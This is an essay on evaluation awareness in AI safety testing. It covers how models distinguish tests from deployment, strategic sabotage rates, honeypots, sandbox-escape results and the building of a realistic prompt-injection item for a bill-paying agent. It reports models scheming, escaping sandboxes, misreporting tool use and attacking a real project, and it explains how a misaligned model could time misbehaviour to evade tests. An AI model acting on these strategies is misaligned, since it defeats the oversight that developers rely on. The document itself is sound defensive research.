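Of the 5,099 attacks, 5,000 are tests. A perfectly realistic attack is therefore about 98% likely to be a test, even though nothing in its wording or setting distinguishes it from an attack in deployment. To infer this, the model only needs to recognise that it is an attack and know roughly how common attacks are in testing and in deployment.

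Mixing harmless items into the test doesn't change this. If the tester adds 90,000 of them, attacks fall from 50% of the test to 5%, but the test still contains 5,000 attacks and deployment still contains 99. Only these two counts matter:

P(test | attack) = test attacks / (test attacks + real attacks)

Harmless items are still useful for measuring over-refusal. But to bring the probability that an attack is a test down to 50%, the tester would have to cut the number of test attacks to 99. The result also depends heavily on how much testing there is. If only 1 input in 10,000 were a test, there would be about 50 test attacks and 100 real ones, and the probability would be 33%.

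A test can still be accurate when the model thinks there is a 98% chance that it is being tested. If the model can't tell test attacks from real ones, it will assign the same 98% to a real attack and respond in the same way. Testers should therefore compare how often the model suspects test attacks with how often it suspects real ones, rather than expect it never to suspect a realistic test.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of evaluation awareness were two to three orders of magnitude more common in traditional alignment tests than in production traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of production rates. Some of the gap between traditional tests and production may come from what the tests ask rather than from unrealistic details, since ordinary traffic presumably contains few comparable situations.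 Similar rates of awareness also don't prove that two sets of inputs are indistinguishable, because the inputs could differ in ways the model doesn't connect with testing.

The base rate also affects how a misaligned model would treat a genuine opportunity. In *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Vojta imagines someone telling an AI that they control a country's nuclear weapons and asking whether to use them as a threat to make the AI ruler of the world. Such a message takes about a minute to write, so it is far more likely to be a test than a real offer, and a cautious AI would turn the offer down even if it were real. Suspicion would protect people in this case, but it would endanger them if the model takes more liberties when it thinks nothing is at stake.

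### From safe tests to dangerous deployment

Some researchers argue that a perfect match is impossible for the models that most need testing. A test of an untrusted AI has to be safe, so the tester limits the harm the AI can do. A useful deployment has to give the AI some power to affect the world, which includes some power to do harm. An AI that can tell whether its actions could cause real damage can therefore tell whether it is in a test. It doesn't have to be right every time, as long as it can identify a few good opportunities to do harm in deployment.

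The same problem makes it hard to check how realistic a test is. As *Bounding eval awareness* explains, testers can't directly measure whether a new model distinguishes tests from deployment without deploying it, but they can't safely deploy it until they know it isn't scheming.

This argument is much weaker for chat. A request for instructions to make a poison can be identical whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. The danger lies in what the person does with the answer, which the model never sees. The argument applies mainly to agents, which can act and then look at the results.

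Even when an agent's actions have different effects in a test than in deployment, the model may see the same thing in both. For example, a tester can intercept a bank transfer and return the usual confirmation. The pretense is harder to maintain if the agent can check the transfer in several other places. A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the agent connected to the real world, but then the test is no longer safe. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in a test of this kind.

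Vojta suggests that an AI could estimate how much effort it would take to fake a situation, instead of looking for proof that the situation is real. An agent with free access to the internet and a large collection of a company's internal documents could check any of them against the others. A few contradictions would be enough to reveal a test, so the tester has to keep every detail consistent. Vojta expects powerful AI to meet such situations regularly, because companies will want to use it for this kind of work.

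A commenter on Vojta's essay objects that a tester could build the environment as the AI explores it, and go back a step whenever the AI notices a contradiction. Vojta agrees that this is possible but suspects that it would take a lot of work. A capable AI would notice flaws often, some would involve details from much earlier in the test, and the tester might end up building most of the environment anyway. Neither side has measured how much work this would take. Vojta calls it a conjecture that the most important situations usually take too much work to fake.

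Testers can make a test realistic with less effort by using work that they really do. An academic could ask a model for help with a genuine grant proposal and check whether the model sabotages its advice. But the test will probably happen after the deadline, so the academic has to hide the confirmation email and the grant portal's status page from the model. Hiding such evidence is manageable for one proposal but would be much harder for a whole company's records.

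### Recognising deployment

Deployment awareness is a model's recognition that it isn't in a test. It occurs when the model sees something a test would almost never contain. The essay *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that even a little deployment awareness can defeat a test that would catch a model with very good evaluation awareness.

A misaligned model that recognises 99% of 1,000 tests and misbehaves in the rest will probably be caught. But if the model behaves well unless it is sure it is in deployment, it will pass all 1,000 tests, even if it recognises none of them. If it is sure in 1% of deployment situations, it can misbehave in those.

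If a test and deployment differ in only 1% of cases, the total variation distance between them is 0.01, and the best possible classifier is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The rate of misbehaviour can then be at most one percentage point higher in deployment than in the test. But that is 10,000 cases in a million, and they could be the ones with the highest stakes. A small distance is therefore reassuring about a model's average behaviour, but it doesn't limit how harmful the model's worst behaviour could be.

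A model without hidden goals can also behave differently in rare deployment situations. If very long documents weakened its refusals and the test contained only short ones, it would pass the test and fail in some real cases. More varied test items could reveal that weakness, but they might not reveal a model that deliberately waits for situations no tester can stage.

How much does a realistic test help against a model with a strategy? Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, examine this with a simple game. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it never writes sabotaged code in the tests. A misaligned assistant that can recognise the tests will pass them all and then sabotage as much as it likes. One that can't tell the difference has to choose a single probability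 of sabotage, *p*, for every task. It will choose the value that maximises

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p* × 10,000

which is the chance of passing the tests multiplied by the expected number of sabotaged tasks afterwards. The best choice is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten tasks. Indistinguishable tests therefore catch this assistant 63% of the time and also limit the damage it does when they miss it.

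Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes finds proof of whether it is in a test or in deployment. If proof of deployment is common in deployment, the assistant can misbehave only when it has that proof. It then passes every test, so running more tests doesn't help. If proof is common in tests but rare in deployment, its absence suggests deployment, and the assistant may misbehave whenever it sees no proof. A test that contains no such proof can then catch it, so running more tests may help.

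Deployment is also usually much larger than any test. In an example from *Deployment Awareness*, a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but misbehaves hundreds of times a day if it handles millions of interactions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that this difference in scale can cause tests to miss failures even when test inputs are no different from deployment inputs. An ordinary flaw that appears once in 10,000 inputs is as hard to find as strategic misbehavior at the same rate. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 30,000 tests, according to a formula that Srivastava derives.

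In a comment on the essay, one reader doubts that deployment awareness deserves its own name. The reader argues that the line between testing and deployment is blurring, since developers monitor released models and increasingly build tests from real work. A scheming model would care whether it could get away with a particular action. For instance, it might act only when it thinks it is running at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Researchers could then miss the danger even after showing that the model can't generally recognise deployment.

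The essay's author largely agrees, but defends the term as a useful correction for people who have heard only of evaluation awareness. OpenAI also puts less weight on the distinction. In its view, a model that follows instructions because a monitor might catch it disobeying is reasoning in an undesirable way, whether in training, testing or deployment.

### Making deployment resemble tests

Total variation distance is symmetric, so a developer can reduce it by changing deployment as well as by changing the tests. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting a deployed model's inputs to the kinds that appeared in testing. If the tests had no internet access, for example, the deployed model would have none either, because otherwise having access would prove that the model was deployed. Vojta suggests lowering the quality of a deployed camera's pictures to match the best fakes testers can make.

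Restrictions like these could work well for narrow tasks, but they make a model less useful for broader ones by limiting the information it has. A model can't prepare a tax return without the person's income, for example, and a company in a hurry may approve every request for information.

A more ambitious version of the proposal is to add test-like flaws to deployment so that the model is less sure whether it is being tested. Suppose that out-of-date files appear in 80% of tests and 5% of real sessions. Finding one multiplies the odds that the session is a test by 16. If the developer adds such files to real sessions until they also appear in 80% of them, finding one no longer changes the odds.

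Vojta considers copying the flaws of tests into real sessions very likely ineffective, and harmful because it would create a false sense of security. Developers can copy only the flaws they know about. Suppose nobody has noticed that slightly odd response times occur in 60% of tests and 5% of real sessions. Observing them still multiplies the odds that a session is a test by 12, and the total variation distance between tests and real sessions is at least 0.55. Developers also can't put errors into information that matters for the task, so a model could learn to use only that information to tell tests from real sessions.

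The objection about unknown flaws applies equally to making tests more realistic, because testers can remove only the flaws they know about. If a model relies on a few obvious cues, copying those cues into deployment might work about as well as removing them from the tests. But copying them, unlike improving the tests, makes the product worse for every user.

Giving a model reasons to doubt that its deployment is real could also change how it behaves there. A little suspicion might make a deployed agent harder to attack, as announcing an evaluation did on one test set in the WARP experiments. But a model that excuses misconduct in simulations, as Claude Fable 5 did, could treat real customers worse if its developer had led it to doubt they were real.

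## Ways to build attack items that resemble deployment inputs

Test writers can edit an existing item, insert a new one into real material, or replay recorded conversations on a new model. These methods remove different fingerprints, and some change what the test measures.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as intent or surface wording. A tester can use such pairs to fill the four groups of inputs described earlier without comparing AdvBench items with ordinary chats.

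The tester varies the wording of an attack item but keeps everything the attacker needs. Each rewrite should change only one thing, unlike Golchin and Wetter's, which changed both the wording and the setting. Someone other than the rewriter should then check that the request is the same in both versions.

Keeping the wording and varying the intent is harder, because a model can judge intent only from what it reads. Changing the intent of a plain harmful request usually means changing its words, but the intent of an injection item also depends on the context. For example, a supplier's email might ask the reader to update the bank details on file. If the user has already told the agent about the new account, the agent should make the change. If not, it should ask first. The email is identical in both cases, so a detector that reads only the email can't tell them apart. Using the same email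 also rules out the differences in style that may have affected Jia and colleagues' test.

Length can also reveal which group an input belongs to. The code released with *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* includes a step that matches the groups by length. One simple method is to sort the inputs into length bands and keep the same number from each group in each band. But matching removes only the differences the tester has thought of.

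Pairs also give more precise results. Suppose a model refuses both versions in 150 of 200 pairs, neither in 20, only the original in 25 and only the rewrite in 5. The rewriting lowers refusals from 87.5% to 77.5%. The standard error of that 10-point difference is

√(25 + 5 − (25 − 5)²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.6 points

With two unrelated sets of 200 items, it would be about 3.8 points, and the tester would need roughly twice as many items to reduce it to 2.6.

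A matched pair can still be unrealistic, because both versions may share the same artificial template. For example, peralice ran a honeypot with and without a line announcing a benchmark. The comparison measured the effect of that line, but it couldn't show whether the version without it looked real to the model.

### Scoring realism and rewriting

Rewriting can also aim directly at realism. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, started with 371 role-playing scenarios that make no attempt to look real. In a typical one, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as an employee who has missed a deadline, and another character asks a question. The procedure has three steps:

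1. A probe scores how much the prompt resembles real use. It comes from the 2025 probing study described earlier and reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes seven more conversational versions, and the one with the highest score becomes the rewrite. If none scores higher than the original, the original stays.
3. Six models answer both versions, and judge models compare each answer with reference answers and label it honest, deceptive or a refusal.

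After the rewriting, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.49 points, while honest answers rose by 12.63 points and refusals by 12.82. Deception fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 29 points for Claude Opus 4.1, but by less than 3 points for the smallest model, GPT-OSS 20B.

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, models lied more on the original test prompts than on the more realistic versions. This suggests that benchmark scores understate honesty, although the paper describes them as "optimistic upper bounds."

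However, the rewriting also changed the task. In one original, a manager asks an employee why the project was late, and Claude Opus 4.1, playing the employee, invents a technical problem. In the rewrite, a user describes the same situation in the first person and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends honesty. Playing a liar on request is consistent with advising a real person not to lie. The researchers checked all 371 rewrites for changes of intent, but they had instructed the rewriter to turn questions put to a character into questions asked by the user. That change may account for much of the 25-point fall.

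The probe is also a doubtful measure of realism. The instructions described real prompts as shorter and less structured, and Devbunova found that a similar probe responded almost entirely to format, so the score could rise because the layout changed, even if the situation became no more believable to the model. Even by the probe's own standard, most rewrites failed, with the share of prompts above its threshold for real use rising only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

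As a control, Xiong and colleagues changed sentences at random, which left that share at 15.1%. This shows that the targeted rewriting affected the score, but it doesn't show why the answers changed. A more useful control would turn the scenarios into requests for advice without raising the score, because if deception fell as much, realism would not be the cause.

They also rank the models by "awareness elasticity", a weighted count of how often answers moved towards or away from honesty, divided by the relative rise in probe score. But that rise comes from Llama's activations and is 0.3 for every model, so dividing by it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking shows which models' answers changed most, but doesn't measure how aware each model was of being tested.

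Their suggestion to pair benchmarks with realistic counterparts and a realism score is still good, but the score needs to be better and the counterparts need to keep the same task.

### Putting the test into real material

A tester can start with real or realistic material and add as little as possible, rather than polishing an artificial item. *LURE* replays a realistic session of an agent at work and adds the test prompt at the end, so most of what the model reads is ordinary work. The method measures realism by searching for remarks about being tested and by having other models estimate how likely each log is to be a test.

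The weak point is where the last message joins the earlier session. If the session has been about a slow database and the last message introduces an unrelated temptation, the change of subject may stand out. Li and colleagues' results suggest that earlier replies from another model can also make the session look more like a test. Once the agent starts to act, it also needs to receive believable tool results.

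The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a tool, built on Petri, that simulates the whole workplace of a coding agent deployed inside an AI company. A fixed, detailed setting gives the auditing model less room to invent convenient tools or implausible results.

*AutoHoney* (2026) places honeypots in four production codebases. For example, an agent asked to tidy up some code might get a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. An automated pipeline generates the honeypots and varies their details. The real code supplies thousands of consistent details that a test writer would otherwise have to invent.

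The researchers gave the models in these tests a conflicting goal through the system prompt, planted documentation, or cues in the code. As far as anyone knows, the models had no misaligned goals of their own. How often they schemed was predicted by whether a goal was present, how strongly it was threatened, and how broad the task was, while urgency had little effect. Even arbitrary goals, such as promoting mechanical pencils, produced substantial scheming.

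The results therefore show how models behave when someone gives them a goal, but don't measure how often they would scheme without one. The goal can also be a fingerprint if companies would rarely give it to a coding agent, as with promoting mechanical pencils. Evaluation awareness usually reduced scheming in these tests, although some models still schemed after recognising the test. The models could evidently recognise tests even when the tests used real code.

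### Siren

Anthropic's newest test of this kind concerns sandboxes, the isolated environments that limit which files and networks an agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help complete the task. Each item gives the model an opportunity to misbehave without involving an attacker, and the incentive to do so comes from the task itself.

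Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), quoting a report in Wired, describes 26 environments, each inside a second sandbox with no connection to the outside world. An agent can therefore escape its environment without reaching anything real.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the environments, tasks and added pressures combine into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of them. They misused what they found, in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

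These rates depend heavily on the wording of the scenario. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by at most 6 points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Naming the sandbox and listing six rules in the system prompt lowered it by 68% to 96%. Whether 21% to 32% is realistic therefore depends on how often real system prompts grant such authority and state such rules. Anthropic presents the results as behaviour under pressure, not as a forecast of how often agents escape in real use.

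O'Rahilly told Wired that training could also be a driving factor in the improvement, because Anthropic had added material on this kind of rule-breaking to both supervised and reinforcement learning. The newer models may have learned to respect boundaries in general, or only to behave well in scenarios that resemble their training. In a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios, the share of runs that used outside material fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. This is some evidence that the models learned to respect boundaries in general, but the same company built both tests, and the tests may share a style.

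O'Rahilly also said that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that holds for Siren, recognising the test makes the models look worse than they are. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in the review that synthetic honeypots are less informative when models can recognise them as artificial.

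### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations recorded with an earlier one. In June 2026, OpenAI described the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.
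3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Count each known kind of misbehaviour with a grader whose instructions no longer change. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual. Most safety test results are never compared with what happens after release, so their errors can go unnoticed for years.

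OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the simulation with its "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Because there were only 13 cases, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 64% and nearly 100%.

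The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the OpenAI researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of their largest errors, including this one, came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that a perfect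 copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

The earlier comparison of awareness rates rests on these results for GPT-5.2:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the conversation a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
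| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

The first two columns agree, which is encouraging but not surprising, because both contain real conversations and GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had taken part in. A new model that has to continue another model's replies might detect a difference.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. OpenAI tested using another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which its employees used the coding agent Codex. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the session's date, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids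 and 49.5% with all of them; random guessing would give 50%. A stronger judge, or an agent free to explore, might still find differences.

### Why replay doesn't replace attack tests

A random sample of traffic contains few attacks. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier invented example, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten. A model that complied with 5% of attacks would comply with an average of 0.5 attacks per sample. To measure that 5% rate to within 2 percentage points, a tester would need about 460 attacks, which would require sampling about 4.6 million conversations.

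OpenAI's filters make planted instructions even rarer in the data. For privacy and technical reasons, OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, traffic from other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. Many indirect injections would arrive through those channels. The results describe ordinary chat, where the main concern is how often a model fails users who aren't attacking it.

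A tester can get more out of the same effort by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this for rare failures in general. If *w*ₕ is the share of traffic in group *h* and *r*ₕ is the failure rate in that group, then

overall rate = Σ *w*ₕ × *r*ₕ

Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of traffic, and the tester examines 50,000 flagged conversations and 50,000 others. The model fails in 2% of the flagged ones and 0.002% of the rest. The failure rate across all traffic is 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.00002, or about 4 in 100,000. A random sample of the same size would contain about four failures, while this one contains about 1,000.

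It contains only one failure among the others, however, and that case accounts for half of the overall rate. The filter finds recognisable attacks, so the estimate is precise for those and very rough for disguised ones, which an ordinary benchmark is most likely to leave out.

Real attacks found in this way would still make good test items, since testers don't have to guess how attackers write. Testers should choose them by what they ask for, because prompts chosen for fooling an older model, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, mostly reveal that model's weaknesses. That may be why these prompts predicted so little about new models. Recorded attacks also can't adapt to a new model's refusals, so tests with live attackers who adapt are still necessary.

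### A public version for outsiders

Only developers have recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

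The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a small change between two models. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before agents were common.

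Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. This is odd because Petri stages high-stakes scenarios, while about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages. Both tests may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour. Alternatively, ordinary failures such as excessive compliance may dominate Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

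WildChat is useful for building attack items because it contains requests that real people typed. But people who know their chats will be published may not be typical attackers. The data set is also public and more than two years old, so newer models may have been trained on its conversations.

### Keeping test designs out of training data

A model may recognise a realistic test because it has read about it, and better formatting won't help much in that case. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning during Apollo's tests and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

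Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that developers remove information about specific training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Cam thinks this is technically feasible and expects it to make reasoning about graders and monitors less useful to a model. It could also preserve developers' ability to catch alignment failures, at least for a while.

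Cam is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful, but says this view rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic, the group Cam works with, is running experiments. Until there are results, the proposal depends on several untested assumptions.

Filtering descriptions of safety tests out of training data assumes that models recognise tests largely from those descriptions. If contrived details give a scenario away, a model that was never trained on text about honeypots may still recognise the test because a password has been left implausibly close to its task. Filtering also assumes that the relevant text can be found. Test designs appear in papers, news stories, forum posts and published code, and a filter that removes the papers may miss discussions of them elsewhere.

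The model must also not recover the information later. It could learn what tests look like from the many artificial, graded environments used in reinforcement learning, without reading about any tests. An agent with web access could look up the published design. The model would know less about safety research, and so be less useful to safety researchers.

A developer could test filtering by training two small models on the same data, with and without the test designs, then comparing how often each model classifies known tests, new tests in the same style and real conversations as tests. If filtering helped only with the known tests, keeping individual items private might work about as well with less effort.

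### Building one injection item

A tester can combine several of these methods, as in the following example of an item for an agent that pays a small firm's bills. The results in the example are invented.

The tester starts with a real job that the firm gave its agent, such as matching a month's invoices with orders and preparing the payments. With the firm's permission, the tester copies the mailbox, files and records into a sealed environment where no payment can go through. The emails contain information about suppliers and customers who never agreed to take part, so the tester replaces their names, addresses and account numbers. The replacements have to be consistent across every file, because a supplier with one name in an email and another on the invoice would reveal that the job is a test.

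Next, the tester chooses an attacker's goal that fits the task, here a payment to the wrong account, because a request unrelated to the bills would be easy to recognize as an attack. The tester plants the instruction in an email from an existing supplier, where that supplier usually puts notes about payment. The instruction matches the supplier's other notes in tone, length and layout, and contains no mention of an AI and nothing alarming. Other items in the set should place the instruction in different documents and positions.

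The harmless twin contains the same email, but the user's instructions confirm the new account, so the agent should make the change. In the attack version, it should hold the payment and ask. Two more versions add a stock phrase from public injection tests that tells the reader to disregard earlier instructions. The phrase makes sense in both the attack and the twin because, in a supplier's email, it can plausibly refer to a previous invoice.

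Before running the item, the tester checks how easily it can be recognised as a test. A strong model, different from the one under test, is shown a real session and a test session without the planted email and asked to pick the real one. If it does much better than 50%, something in the surroundings distinguishes the test from real use. The planted email needs a separate comparison with real fraudulent emails the firm has received. If there are none, the tester can check whether the setting is realistic but not whether the attack is, and should report that.

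The judge's explanations can help the tester decide what to revise, but they may be wrong, so the tester changes one suspected clue at a time and repeats the comparison. An item revised until one judge can no longer identify it as a test may still be recognizable to other models. The last check should therefore use a different model and a differently worded question, with a passing score chosen in advance.

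The model under test then works through each version 100 times. A program checks whether the agent changed the account, and a search of its reasoning counts remarks about being tested. Afterwards, the model sees each log in a new conversation and judges whether it came from a test. The full report might look like this:

| Version | Holds the payment or asks | Mentions a test | Calls the log a test when asked |
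|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, stock phrase | 95% | 6% | 58% |
| Attack, no stock phrase | 62% | 1% | 31% |
| Harmless, stock phrase | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Harmless, no stock phrase | 8% | 1% | 30% |
| Real sessions, nothing planted | not applicable | 1% | 28% |

A test with only the first version would have measured an attack success rate of 5%, but the rate is 38% without the phrase. The phrase also makes the agent query 40% of legitimate changes instead of 8%, and makes the session look more like a test. The versions without it look about as real to the model as the firm's own sessions.

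These awareness rates don't show whether the agent has what cheema calls "evaluation invariance", meaning that it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The tester can get a rough idea by repeating the attack once with an announcement that it is a test and once with a neutral sentence of the same length, as in the WARP experiments. If the score rises from 62% to 85% with the announcement but stays at 62% with the neutral sentence, the agent's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. The original score could then have been inflated even if the agent recognized only a modest share of the tests without saying so.

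One item shows how a model handles one email, however often the tester runs it. For *k* items with *m* runs each, the results are worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same item. If *ρ* is 0.5, 50 items with 20 runs each are worth about 95 independent results, and 200 items with 5 runs each are worth about 333. Both plans take 1,000 runs, but the second requires four times as many handmade items. If a realistic item takes a day to build, that is 150 more days of work. Language models can draft the items more cheaply, at the risk of giving them all the same style.

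An email that redirects a payment in 38% of runs can also be used to commit fraud. The tester should tell the agent's developer about it before publishing anything. The tester can then publish the procedure, the harmless twins, the recognition results and all the rates, but withhold the attack emails. Withholding them also keeps them out of the training data of later models. Because outsiders then can't check whether the attacks are as realistic as reported, an independent group should have access to the full set and rerun a sample.
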